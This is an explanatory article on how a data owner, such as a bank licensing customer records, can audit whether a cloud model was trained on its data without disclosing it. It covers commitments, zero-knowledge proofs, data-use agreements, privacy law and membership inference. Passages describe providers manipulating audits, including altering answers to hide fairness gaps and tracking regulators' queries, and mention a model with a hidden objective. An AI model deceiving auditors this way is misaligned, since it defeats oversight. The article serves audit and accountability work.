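# How to audit what a cloud-hosted model was trained on without showing the provider your data

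## What has to be checked, and who must not see what?

Training-data auditing means trying to find out whether particular data was used to train a machine-learning model. During training, a program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output, until the outputs fit a large collection of examples called the training set. Many companies keep the weights and the training set on their own servers and sell only the use of the model over the internet, an arrangement called machine learning as a service. A customer can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see what the training set contained.

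*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) gives two typical cases: a scholarly publisher that suspects a developer of training a language model on its journals, and an AI company that wants to know whether a competitor tuned a model on its proprietary dataset. Such data owners can often run their own texts through the suspect model and study the output. The problem is harder for an owner that cannot show its data to the model's provider because the data are personal, a trade secret, or covered by a data-use agreement (a contract that permits stated uses and limits copying and disclosure).

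### The bank, the provider and the auditor

Suppose a bank licenses 30,000 customer records to a fintech company, which may use them only to build one credit-scoring model. Each record holds 23 facts about a customer, including credit limit, age, education, marital status and six months of bills, payments and arrears, plus a label showing whether the customer defaulted the following month. A year later, another company starts selling a second credit model from the cloud, and the bank suspects that this model was also trained on its records. In *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Sharma (2026) builds a cryptographic protocol for a very similar case and tests it on a public dataset of Taiwanese credit-card clients with the same fields.

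The bank is the data owner, and it wants to keep its records secret. The provider is the company that sells the second model, and it wants to keep both its weights and its training set secret. Anyone with a copy of the weights could run the model without paying. The training set may be worth as much to a competitor, and may contain other people's data under other confidentiality terms. The third party is an auditor, such as a regulator, a court's expert or a contractor, who has to reach a verdict that both sides can accept.

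Sending the provider the 30,000 records and asking whether they are in the training set would expose the data without producing a reliable answer. If the provider never had the records, the bank would have disclosed the finances of 30,000 people to it. If the provider did have them, it would learn which records the bank is looking for and could delete them from its files before anyone else looks. Either way, the bank would have to take the word of the provider, which has the most to lose from a yes. Feeding the records to the model one at a time is little better, since every query arrives on the provider's servers, where the provider may log it and even use it to train the next version. If the provider is the fintech company itself, it already holds the records, so sending them would do less harm, but it would still learn what the bank was testing for.

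Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2022), in *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, named this kind of problem a verification dilemma. A party that wants to prove one fact about secret information must either disclose far more than that fact or go without the proof. In a trade-secret lawsuit, for example, the plaintiff has to tell the defendant what the defendant allegedly took, but a trade secret keeps its legal protection only while it stays secret. A plaintiff who puts too much into a public filing loses the secret even if the case fails. An innocent provider also faces this dilemma, since it could clear itself by opening its training set but may prefer to settle a bad claim instead.

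Lawyers usually respond with a neutral expert and a confidentiality agreement. The agreement lets the owner claim damages after a leak, if the owner can find the leak and prove the harm, but it does nothing to prevent the leak. Bamberger and colleagues describe a dispute between Calendar Research and the ticket seller StubHub in which the parties had shown confidential business information to a neutral settlement expert. After the talks failed, StubHub tried to hire the expert as its own witness, but the court disqualified him.

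The EU's General Data Protection Regulation adds a further obstacle for personal data. Article 5 ties their use to the purposes for which the holder collected them, so even disclosing them to an auditor may be a new violation, as Sharma points out. The regulation does leave room for using personal data in legal claims, so Sharma goes too far in treating Article 5 as ruling out every method that hands the dataset to a court or a forensic expert. But the bank would still have to justify each disclosure, and it would prefer a method that needs none.

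The auditor also needs to hide its questions from the provider. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the keywords that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, ran the same searches and deleted what it found, so the regulators saw a cleaner platform than the real one. Godinot and colleagues also calculate that in a fairness audit with 400 test queries split evenly between two groups, a provider can hide a gap one percentage point over the permitted limit by changing two answers. Their subject is discrimination, not training data, but a provider that recognises the bank's records among its incoming queries could manipulate its answers in the same way.

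### Three claims that need different evidence

The question "Did they use our data?" can refer to at least three claims. Here, D is the bank's records, T is the second model's training set, and L is all the data the provider has permission to use for that model.

The bank alleges that D and T overlap, meaning that at least one restricted record went into training. Positive traces can establish this without the auditor knowing anything about the rest of T. How much overlap the bank has to show depends on what it wants. Niu and colleagues distinguish a verdict on a single document, a verdict on a collection, and a list of the documents the provider probably used. A verdict on the collection may be enough to open a dispute, but the bank needs the list to demand the deletion of particular records.

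A provider may instead claim that it trained only on licensed data, meaning that T lies entirely inside L. No number of harmless samples from T can prove this, so the auditor needs a complete inventory of the training set. *DCS* (2026), a paper on detecting copyright infringement, reports that some developers could not supply one even if they wanted to, because they kept no full record of their sources. L is also hard to define, because a licence permits particular uses of data. The same 30,000 records are inside L for the fintech company's first model and outside it for the second.

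The remaining claim is that particular data was left out, meaning that D and T have no record in common. This is the negation of the bank's accusation, but failing to prove the accusation does not prove the negation. In Niu and colleagues' tests, the auditor starts by assuming the data was not used and rejects that assumption only if the model's outputs provide strong enough evidence against it. If a test finds nothing, the records may have been absent, or they may have left too faint a trace to detect. An innocent provider therefore needs stronger evidence, as does a bank customer who has asked for erasure and wants to know that it happened.

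*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) describes another difficulty with both licensed-only and exclusion claims. Even if an inspector finds nothing improper in the dataset a provider presents, the provider may have trained the model on a different one. An auditor has to establish both what the dataset contains and that the model's weights came from it and nothing else.

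### How much of the model the auditor can see

What an auditor can establish depends on their access to the model, which comes in roughly four levels. At the lowest level, the auditor sees only the model's answers, which for the bank's suspect model would be "approve" or "decline". *Auditing Training Data in Generative Music Models via Black-Box Membership Inference* (2026) assumes this level of access. Its auditor submits a text prompt and receives a piece of audio, with no likelihood scores.

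At the next level, the answers come with probabilities, such as a 13.7 percent chance of default or, for a language model, the probability of each word or word fragment given the preceding text. The methods of Niu and colleagues depend on these probabilities. Both papers call their setting "black-box", so an owner cannot tell from that label alone whether a method will run on a given service.

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) compares how many queries an auditor needs to detect unequal treatment, depending on which model outputs the auditor can see. For one model, the average fell from 2,349 with only decisions to 708 with logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. This result is also about fairness, so the reduction for a training-data audit could be larger or smaller. But each query the bank avoids means one fewer customer record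 on someone else's server.

The higher levels are access to the weights, which allows the auditor to run the model privately and examine its internal computations, and access to the training records themselves. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites an exercise in which teams looked for an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. A team with the weights and the training data found it, but a team limited to the public interface did not. One exercise is thin evidence, but it is consistent with earlier work, cited by Reuel and colleagues, which warns that outside evaluations alone can mislead.

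Providers have their own reasons to refuse access, since even logits can reveal proprietary details. Reuel and colleagues cite work that used logits to extract a model's hidden dimension, the width of its internal layers. They add that it is unclear how much of a practical threat this is.

### The basic tools

Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to make a statistical guess about whether a given record was in its training set. It relies on the fact that models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on, as *Your Privacy Depends on Others* (2026) describes. Because a good model can also be confident about records it was not trained on, the auditor needs to compare its behaviour on similar records that were certainly not in the training set. When the signal from each record is weak, the auditor can pool many records and test the whole collection, which is called dataset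 inference.

A commitment fixes data without revealing them. Bamberger and colleagues compare it to a locked box. The owner puts a document inside, hands over the box and keeps the key, so the recipient cannot read the document and the owner can no longer swap it. A digital commitment is a short value computed from the data and a random number. The bank could publish one for its 30,000 records today and prove years later that it had not altered any of them.

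A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. Bamberger and colleagues, including Shafi Goldwasser, who co-invented the idea in 1985, explain it with a man who claims he can count the needles on a pine tree at a glance. His friend secretly pulls off a handful, and he tells her only how many are missing. If his number matches her count of the needles in her hand, she has good reason to believe him, but she still doesn't know how many needles the tree has. Someone who was bluffing could guess right by luck, but she can repeat the test to make that as unlikely as she wants.

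In the bank's case, the provider might use such a proof to show that it computed its weights from a dataset it had committed to beforehand, which is one form of proof of training. Bamberger and colleagues stress that a zero-knowledge proof does not show that the committed data are the real data of the case. That assurance has to come from elsewhere, such as older records, an outside audit or the threat of punishment for perjury.

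Another approach uses secure hardware, a processor that isolates a computation from the machine's operator and signs a statement, called an attestation, of which program ran. The bank and the provider could both send it their data and get back the result with the attestation, provided they trust the processor's manufacturer. Godinot and colleagues count the need for this trust among the approach's main limitations.

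Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result from their combined secrets without a trusted third party. They exchange messages, and each learns only the agreed result. For example, three colleagues can find their average salary this way. The first adds a large random number to her salary and privately tells the second the sum. He adds his salary and privately tells the third the new total. She adds hers and reports back to the first, who subtracts the random number and divides by three. This simple version fails if two of them share what they know or someone lies, but serious protocols guard against that. A computation that finds only which items two lists have in common is called a private set intersection.

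These tools leave open who has to reveal what. Bamberger and colleagues give the example of a company that accuses a rival of stealing its customer list. The accuser can commit to its list, have the rival reveal its own, and prove in zero knowledge that the two lists share some number of entries. The court can also reverse the roles, so that the accuser reveals its list and the rival provides the proof. Or both sides can commit to their lists and jointly compute the overlap without revealing anything else.

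The bank would want the first arrangement and the provider the second, but only the joint computation protects the secrets of both. Even then, the number of shared entries proves theft only if the rival had no other way to get the names, as Bamberger and colleagues assume. The bank cannot assume the same of the provider, because the bank's customers also borrow elsewhere and another lender may have given the provider some of the same facts.

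### The licensed-data problem

The bank's question appears almost word for word in Reuel and colleagues' catalogue of unsolved problems. They distinguish between assessment, such as finding out what kind of data a model learned from, and verification, which means confirming or refuting that a particular model was trained on a particular dataset. Under verification they list two open challenges about licences: to formalise the check that a developer used licensed data correctly, and to verify that a developer did not train on specific licensed data where the licence does not allow it.

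Formalising a check means stating it so exactly that a program can return yes or no. That is easy for "these two files share a record" but much harder for "used for one credit model only", which refers to a purpose, a contract and a boundary between one model and the next. Before any cryptography could begin, the parties would have to agree on whether a second model that starts from the weights of the first counts as a new use.

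The most direct approach that Reuel and colleagues found was a 2023 protocol by Choi and colleagues for what those researchers call proof of training data. The provider shows a verifier that given weights result from training on a given dataset. Reuel and colleagues name three gaps in it:

- The provider has to disclose its training data, weights and code to the verifier.
- The protocol does not reliably catch small additions to the training data.
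- It does not apply where the developer cannot know all the data before training starts, as when a model goes on learning from new interactions.

The gap about small additions is probably the worst one for the bank, since 30,000 records could easily be a small addition to a large training set. The disclosure requirement only moves the verification dilemma from the bank to the provider. Reuel and colleagues mention membership inference as an alternative that needs only black-box access, and ask how to make it work at scale. They also expect that checking fair use of data may require new legal frameworks as well as technical ones. Cryptographers have since tried to solve parts of the problem, for example with Sharma's protocol.

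### Four tests for any method

The bank first has to ask what a method reveals and to whom. Calling a method "private" doesn't answer this, because the method can hide the records from the auditor but show them to the provider, or hide the records themselves but reveal how many there are.

Methods also differ in whose cooperation they need. The bank can query a public model without permission. But only the provider can prove how it trained the model, and a provider with something to hide will not volunteer that proof, so any method that relies on it needs a contract, a regulator or a court to compel the provider.

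The bank handed over its records before it suspected anything, so a method that requires a deliberate mark in the data before release, or a commitment from the provider before training, may protect the next licence but comes too late for this one. Timing also matters after the audit. Sharma objects that multi-party computation requires the parties to be online together and leaves nothing for a regulator to check months later, whereas anyone can verify a suitably built zero-knowledge proof at any time.

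The last consideration is the strength of the evidence. For a statistical method, this depends on the false-positive rate, the share of unused records that the test wrongly flags. At a rate of one percent, a test of all 30,000 records would flag about 300 even if the provider had never trained on any of them, so 300 hits would not be evidence of training. A cryptographic proof can make the chance of error negligible, but only for the statement it proves. If that statement concerns a dataset that the provider chose to commit to, the bank still has to find out whether the model it is worried about was trained on that dataset.

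## What do data-use agreements and licences restrict?

A data-use agreement limits what the recipient may do with the records, which gives the owner grounds for a complaint if the recipient misuses them. It can also limit the audit itself, if the party that suspects misuse holds the records under someone else's terms. The bank wrote the terms for the fintech company, so those terms do not stop the bank from showing its own records to an auditor, although privacy law might. A university that holds a hospital's patient records has less freedom, because its agreement with the hospital governs every step it takes to find out whether a company trained a diagnostic model on those records.

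Many US universities use a standard data-use agreement from the Federal Demonstration Partnership (FDP), an association of research institutions and federal agencies. The March 2024 version has an attachment for limited data sets (FDP, 2024). These are patient records without names, telephone numbers and 14 other kinds of direct identifier, though they may still contain treatment dates and postcodes. The term comes from the privacy rule under HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law. Section 164.514(e) of that rule lets a hospital share a limited data set only with a recipient that signs a data-use agreement (eCFR, *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, as of July 2026).

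### Permitted purpose

Under the HIPAA rule, a hospital may share a limited data set only for research, public health or health care operations, and the agreement must set out the permitted uses and who may receive the data. FDP's form is narrower and lets the recipient use the data only for a project that the parties describe in an attachment. Whether the recipient may train a model therefore depends mostly on the wording of that description. "Develop a model that predicts readmission" allows one model and probably excludes a second, commercial one. If the description is "Improve care through data analysis", the parties could disagree about whether it covers training at all.

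The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) controls access to human genomic data in a similar way. A researcher describes the proposed work in one or two paragraphs, and approval lasts a year. Under NIH's mandatory Data Use Certification Agreement, any use outside that description needs a new request. PhysioNet, a repository run by an MIT laboratory, distributes de-identified hospital records called MIMIC under a licence that allows only lawful scientific research.

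These clauses restrict audits as well as the misuse that audits are meant to detect. The university may have received its records to study readmissions, for example, and testing a company's model is a different activity. A researcher with MIMIC data could argue that such a test is scientific research, but that argument is weaker if the results are meant for a lawsuit.

### Onward disclosure

FDP's form forbids the recipient to give any third party access to the data without the owner's written consent, unless the law requires it. Authorised people who need the data for the project are exempt. The HIPAA rule also limits further disclosure and requires the recipient to hold its agents to the same terms. PhysioNet's licensees may not share access with anyone else.

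Such clauses are meant to keep records away from companies that might misuse them, but a membership test on a cloud model sends records to just such a company. To find out how confident the model is about a patient's discharge note, the university has to put the note, or most of it, into a query. Testing 1,000 notes means making 1,000 disclosures to the company under suspicion, whatever it does with them afterwards.

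NIH and PhysioNet have both explicitly applied their terms to AI services. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) treats entering controlled-access data into a public AI tool through a prompt as a breach of the agreement. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) also treats it as a breach to send records through an API, the interface programs use to query an online model.

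PhysioNet's notice is not entirely consistent, since it also sets conditions for researchers who use cloud services anyway. The service must not keep the data, train on them or let its staff review them. PhysioNet warns that it cannot verify what any outside service does, and tells researchers to avoid services whose practices they cannot fully verify themselves. Its earlier policy, *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023), suggested particular services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI with human review switched off. The current notice endorses none and recommends models that researchers run on their own machines.

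An auditor can hardly meet the verification condition. The university wants to query the model because it doubts what the provider says about how it handles data, so it has little reason to trust the provider's promise to delete the queries. Running a model locally doesn't help if the suspect model is available only in the cloud.

Removing more identifying details may lift the HIPAA restrictions but leave the contractual ones in place. HIPAA's restrictions no longer apply once a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including every date more exact than a year, and knows of no way to identify a patient from what remains. They also no longer apply if an expert determines that the risk of identification is very small. The hospital could then query the model with the stripped records, although altered notes might produce a weaker response from a model trained on the full ones. A licensee's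 contract may cover de-identified data too. For example, MIMIC is already de-identified, but PhysioNet still restricts where it can go.

### Is a trained model derived data?

If a licence covers only the files, a recipient could delete them at the end of the project and keep selling a model trained on them. Neither the HIPAA section on limited data sets nor FDP's form mentions models. The form encourages the recipient to publish the project's results after the data owner has had 30 days to review the manuscript. A company could argue that its model is one of those results. The owner could answer that a model able to reproduce parts of the records still contains them, but the form has no definition that would settle the dispute.

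An NIH notice classifies a generative model trained on the agency's genomic records, including the model's parameters, as a "Data Derivative", so the model falls under the same transfer ban as the records. Approved researchers may develop such a model if NIH has approved that use, but they may share it only with collaborators who also have approval, and they may not keep it after the project closes. The notice does not define sharing, so it is less clear whether letting outsiders query the model while keeping its weights private counts as sharing.

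NIH described these terms as interim, pending further guidance. It has since drafted a broader policy on controlled-access data, and its *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026) collects the responses received up to 18 March 2026. Anyone planning an audit of genomic data should check whether a final policy has replaced the 2025 notice.

PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) takes a similar position in softer language, advising researchers to treat any model derived from the records as sensitive and to share it only through PhysioNet, under the agreement that covers the source data. For a data owner, an agreement with wording like NIH's is much more useful than one that doesn't mention models. Under such wording, proof that a model was trained on the records is also proof of a breach that concerns the model itself, even if the provider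 has already deleted every file.

### Retention and destruction

The HIPAA section sets no date for destroying a limited data set. FDP's form leaves the disposal instructions to an attachment, but lets the recipient keep one copy to verify the research later, or if record-keeping rules require it or disposal is infeasible. The contract's restrictions still apply to that copy. PhysioNet's licence has no destruction clause, though its duties also continue after termination.

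An auditor who finds the records on a former licensee's server may therefore not have found a breach. The licensee may be entitled to keep a copy, so the auditor has to show that it used the copy for something else. The archival exception can also help a university that wants to run its own audit, because if it had to destroy every copy when its project ended, it would have no data left to test the suspect model with. But the exception lets the university keep the data only as far as those record-keeping needs require, and investigating a company's product is not clearly the same as checking one's own research.

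Deleting files does not remove what a model has learned from them. Whether a provider can prove that it has removed that information is a separate technical problem.

### When may an auditor see the records?

The objection to showing an auditor the records is based on two parts of Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Sharma reads Article 5(1)(b), on purpose limitation, as barring the disclosure, and Article 5(2), on accountability, as requiring the bank to demonstrate that someone misused its data.

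Both readings are stricter than the regulation. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits further processing that is incompatible with the original purpose, and the bank could reasonably argue that investigating the misuse of customer records is compatible with the purpose for which it collected them. Article 5(2) requires a controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data are processed, to demonstrate its own compliance, but not to prove somebody else's violation. If anything, Article 5(2) helps the bank, because a provider that chose to train on personal data is normally a controller too and must be able to show that it did so lawfully.

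Under Article 28 of the regulation, the bank can also engage an auditor as a processor, which must handle the data only on the bank's documented instructions, keep it confidential and return or delete all of it afterwards. Article 9 allows even health data and other sensitive categories to be used where necessary for a legal claim. For ordinary financial records, the bank could rely on its legitimate interests under Article 6. A court can add a confidentiality order that limits who sees the material.

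The remaining conflict is about necessity, because the bank may disclose only as much as the purpose requires. If 500 records would settle the matter, the bank will struggle to justify handing over 30,000. As audit methods that reveal none of the data improve, handing over all of it will become harder to defend.

US health law leads to a similar result. A hospital can hire an auditor as a business associate, HIPAA's term for an outside firm that handles patient data on the hospital's behalf. The hospital may reasonably rely on the auditor's statement that a request covers only the minimum necessary data, but it may not hand over entire medical records without a specific justification. *Limited Data Set Usage*, guidance from the US health department (HHS), confirms that a hospital can combine a business associate agreement and a data-use agreement in one document. More simply, a university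 that received the data under FDP's form can ask for written consent from the hospital, which has its own reasons to want the audit's results.

Genomic data from NIH are much harder to bring into a dispute. They come with a Certificate of Confidentiality, a statutory protection that bars holders from disclosing identifiable, sensitive information about a research participant in any federal, state or local proceeding without that participant's consent. The exception for disclosures required by law does not cover these proceedings, and FDP's form states that recipients must assert the certificate against subpoenas and court orders. The certificate allows disclosure for other scientific research that complies with the rules on human subjects, so a custodian might be able to test a model as part of an approved study but still be unable to submit the underlying records in court.

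Unless the data is under such a certificate, the owner can usually share it with an auditor under the right contract, as long as they share no more than necessary. Sharing it with the suspected provider is much harder to justify, because the provider does not work for the owner and has an interest in the outcome.

### Trade secrets

A dataset with no personal information can still be too risky to send because it may be a trade secret. US and EU law protect it as one only if its secrecy gives it commercial value and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court explained that a holder loses the property right in a secret by disclosing it to people with no duty to keep it confidential. Showing the data to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement normally preserves the protection.

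Whether a query preserves trade-secret protection depends on the terms of the service. A business contract may require the provider to keep inputs confidential. An owner that pastes a proprietary dataset into a consumer chatbot whose terms let the company keep inputs and train on them will have trouble persuading a court that it took reasonable steps to keep the data secret. Deleting the copies can sometimes contain a privacy breach, but it cannot restore secrecy once the information has become generally known. The provider will probably demand equally strict terms before it lets an auditor see its weights or training set.

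### Audit rights at a cloud provider

The HIPAA section, FDP's form and PhysioNet's licence give the data owner no right to inspect the recipient's systems. The first two rely on the recipient to report its own violations. FDP's attachment for limited data sets requires the report within five business days of discovery. Under the HIPAA section, a hospital that knows of a pattern of material violations must take reasonable steps to end them and, if those fail, stop sharing the data and report the problem to the government. The section doesn't require the hospital to look for violations.

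NIH reserves more power. Researchers must report a violation within 24 hours of identifying it and send a detailed written account within three business days of that notice. NIH or a body it appoints may also investigate, and the researchers agree to cooperate. These terms might let an investigator into a university's computing cluster, but they give NIH no contractual claim on a company that got the data from someone else and never signed an agreement.

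The same limit applies to the bank. If the fintech company trained the suspect model itself, a well-drafted licence could give the bank's auditor access to file inventories, training logs and saved versions of the model. If the fintech company passed the records to a third party, the bank can look for traces of the transfer at the fintech company, but its contract gives it no right to inspect the third party's servers.

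A company that only rents out the computers, by contrast, is usually a processor under the GDPR, and Article 28 requires its contract to allow audits, including inspections, by the customer or an auditor the customer appoints. Large cloud companies often prefer to satisfy this with reports from independent auditors, partly because a customer walking through a shared data centre might see other customers' information. Those reports typically cover security controls, such as who can open a storage account, but they do not list which files a particular training run read. The right to audit belongs to the cloud company's customer, which here is the fintech company, not the bank.

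Even with a broad audit clause, an inspector cannot examine records that nobody kept, or be sure that the files provided are the ones used to train the model. For its next licence, the bank could require the recipient to log every training run that uses the data, keep the logs for several years, publish a commitment to the training set before each run, and admit a neutral auditor on request. The bank should also define "derived data" to include model weights, as NIH does.

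### What happens after a proven breach?

The contractual remedies are modest. FDP's form makes the recipient liable for damages from its use of the data and lets either party end the agreement with 30 days' notice. NIH can cut off a researcher's institution from all NIH controlled-access genomic data, which is a serious threat to a university but not to a company that never had approved access. Neither text sets out a procedure for taking a commercial model off the market.

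The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has ordered companies to delete models. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the remedy to the 2019 Cambridge Analytica case, in which the FTC ordered the deletion of any algorithms or equations that originated "in whole or in part" from data illegally collected from Facebook users. In January 2021, a settlement with the FTC gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy all models and algorithms developed wholly or partly with illegally collected user data.

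That wording would suit the bank, whose 30,000 records might be a tiny fraction of a provider's training set. But the bank cannot obtain such an order just by proving a breach of contract, because the FTC acts against unfair or deceptive practices and chooses its own cases. The FTC may also be growing less willing to use the remedy. According to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*, Commissioner Mark Meador described the deletion of data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", but insisted that all options remained available.

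Meador spoke on 30 March 2026, the day the FTC announced a settlement over photographs from the dating service OkCupid. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* alleges that in September 2014 OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos, with demographic and location data, to Clarifai, an AI company that OkCupid's founders had invested in. The companies had no formal agreement, and OkCupid did not restrict what Clarifai could do with the photos and data. The FTC's case rested on OkCupid's broken promises to its users, and the complaint does not allege that Clarifai trained a model on the photos.

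The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) prohibits OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas from misrepresenting their privacy practices. It does not require anyone to delete photos or models, though some accounts of the case treat it as another deletion order. The two companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and Clarifai is not a party to the order.

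The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos. Nine days later, the company told Representative Lori Trahan's office that it had also deleted any models trained on them. This was more than eleven years after the transfer, and Clarifai did not disclose how long the models had been in use.

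## Can the owner tell from the model's answers?

The bank has no right to inspect the second company's servers, but it can buy access to the credit model like any other customer, send in records and study the answers. Researchers have worked on tests of this kind for about ten years. The tests can give good evidence if the owner has the right comparison data. Otherwise, they can lead the owner to accuse an innocent provider, and the owner often cannot tell how likely that is.

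### Testing one record

*Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) introduced the basic method. Suppose one of the bank's customers paid on time. The bank sends the 23 facts about this customer to the model, which returns a 13.7 percent chance of default. This means the model gave a probability of 86.3 percent to what happened.

The bank turns that probability into a score. One common score is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability, which is 0.15 here and falls as predictions improve. Another is the logit, the logarithm of 0.863 divided by 0.137, which is 1.84 here and rises with confidence in the right answer.

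A logit of 1.84 means little by itself, because a customer with no arrears is easy to predict. The bank needs to estimate what the logit would be with and without this customer in the training set. It can do this by training its own reference models, also called shadow models, on similar data, some including the record and some not. According to the 2016 paper, an auditor can train them on the cloud service that produced the suspect model, such as Google's Prediction API, without knowing what type of model the service builds.

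Say that the reference models trained without the record give logits that average 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and those trained with it average 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.3. (These numbers are invented, but the spread does tend to be smaller for training records.) The bank fits a bell curve to each group and compares the heights of the two curves at 1.84:

likelihood ratio = height of the "with" curve / height of the "without" curve = 1.318 / 0.277 ≈ 4.8

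The observed score is nearly five times as likely if the record was in the training set as if it wasn't. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (Niu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why many of the strongest tests use this ratio. If the two curves are right, no other test based on the same score detects more training records at the same false-positive rate.

Finally, the bank sets a threshold that few records left out of training would pass. In this example, about 5 percent of models trained without the customer would still produce a ratio of 4.8 or more. A bank that accepts a false-positive rate of only 1 percent could not flag this customer.

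How many records a test can detect depends on how strongly the model memorises them. In *Anonymity Unveiled*, Chen and Pattabiraman (2025) ran a likelihood-ratio test with 128 reference models against an image classifier they had trained themselves in a laboratory. The test found 27 percent of the training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. Niu, Yun and colleagues also assume that the auditor can copy the provider's architecture and training method and draw data from the same population, but the bank knows neither the architecture nor the method.

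### Counting hits among 30,000 records

Suppose the bank believes its test has a false-positive rate of 1 percent, so it expects 300 hits by chance, and it gets 450. If errors on different records are independent, the count for an innocent provider should usually stay within about 35 of 300, so 450 would look conclusive if the 1 percent rate were correct. At a rate of 1.5 percent, an innocent provider's model would be expected to produce 450 hits. The bank would therefore have to know the rate for this model and these records to within a fraction of a percentage point.

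Partial use is even harder to detect. If the provider trained on 1,000 of the records and the test catches 5 percent of those, the expected number of hits rises only from 300 to 340. Even if 150 of the 450 hits were real, the bank could not tell which ones, so it could not list the records it wants deleted.

The owner can measure the false-positive rate by running the test on records that the provider certainly did not use and counting the hits. This works only if those records are as easy to predict as the suspect ones. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) shows how a provider could use this problem in court. In the paper's experiments, the tests often flagged unused records that closely resembled a training record. A provider accused of using one customer's file could show that the same test also flags similar customers whose files it never had,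 and argue that the test detects a type of customer instead of a particular one.

### Why single texts are harder still

With large language models, the signal from one record almost disappears, because the provider typically trains on trillions of words and uses most texts only once. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) re-examined a well-known test called Min-K% Prob, which flags a passage as training data if the model assigns fairly high probabilities to even the least likely words in it.

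Earlier researchers had tried a test that scores passages for signs that the model was trained on them. They used Wikipedia passages from before 2023, which were in the training data, and later ones, which could not have been. The test had an AUC of about 0.7, meaning that a random training passage got a more suspicious score than a random unused one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Maini and colleagues compared used and unused Wikipedia passages from the same period, the AUC fell to about 0.5.

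They then replaced the older training passages with older passages that the model had not trained on. The AUC went back up to 0.7 even though neither group was in the training set, so the test had been detecting the age of the text.

### Pooling many weak signals

Maini and colleagues therefore turned to dataset inference, a name that Maini had introduced with other co-authors in 2021 for a method of detecting stolen models. Their version for language models has four steps:

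1. The owner supplies a suspect set, which the provider may have used, and a held-out set from the same source, which the provider cannot have obtained. An author might use published chapters and unpublished drafts.
2. The auditor runs both sets through the model and computes 52 membership scores for each text. Some use the loss directly, and others measure how it changes after typos or synonyms.
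3. Using half of each set, the auditor fits a linear model that weights the scores by how well they separate the two sets. This is necessary because a score that works on philosophy papers may fail on medical abstracts.
4. The linear model gives each text in the remaining halves a single number, and a t-test checks whether the two averages differ by more than chance would explain.

The t-test produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the provider had not used the suspect set. Maini and colleagues tried the method on Pythia, a family of open language models whose training set, the Pile, is public. With 1,000 texts from each set, the test on the largest Pythia model gave p-values below 0.1 for all 20 parts of the Pile, and some were below 10⁻³⁰. For more than half of the parts, about 100 texts were enough. Larger models and models trained on data with duplicates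 were easier to test.

The researchers also compared unused texts with other unused texts, and none of the 20 comparisons gave a false positive. That is encouraging, but a test with a true false-positive rate of 10 percent would still have about a 12 percent chance of giving none in 20 comparisons.

### The held-out set is the weak point

The t-test detects any difference between the two sets. The auditor can blame the difference on training only if the sets were otherwise alike.

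If the bank had chosen its 30,000 customers at random from a pool of 100,000, the other 70,000 would be an excellent held-out set, provided that the second company had not received their records from someone else. But a bank is more likely to license the records of all its customers from one region or one year, or of those with complete payment histories. The remaining customers would then differ in ways that affect how predictable their records are, and the bank could mistake the effects of an economic downturn for evidence of training.

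Even an official test split can be a poor match for the training set. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) examined an image collection whose test split came from the same camera locations as its training set. A program that looked only at the images could still tell the two sets apart with an AUC of up to 0.847. The bank should run the same check before it queries the suspect model. If a program can separate the licensed customers from the held-out ones without using the model, a difference in the model's answers is weak evidence that it was trained on the licensed customers' data.

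Maini and colleagues also require the held-out set to be strictly private, but the auditor has to run it through the model. On a cloud service, that puts the held-out records on the provider's servers, so the bank could not safely reuse them to test the provider's next model.

### Can such a test ever prove training?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that it generally cannot. To accuse a provider, the owner has to show that the model's behaviour would be very unlikely if the provider had left the data out. The relevant false-positive rate is therefore:

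false-positive rate = probability that the test flags the data, over repeated trainings of the same model without that data

To measure it, the owner would need the provider's full training set and method, and enough money to retrain the model several times. An owner who had the training set could check it directly for their data and would not need the test.

Running the test on other unused records can give the wrong false-alarm rate for the record in question. Suppose half of all training runs without a certain record still produce a model that predicts it perfectly, while no run predicts any of the comparison records well. The test would wrongly flag this record half the time, but an auditor with one finished model and only the comparison records would see no false alarms and estimate the rate at zero.

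Zhang and colleagues discuss three attempts to get around this. Some researchers compare the suspect texts with texts published after the model's training cutoff, which brings back the Wikipedia problem. Others use only texts from just before and just after the cutoff. This reduces the mismatch but covers a narrow slice of data, and the provider may have collected its copy of that source a year before the cutoff.

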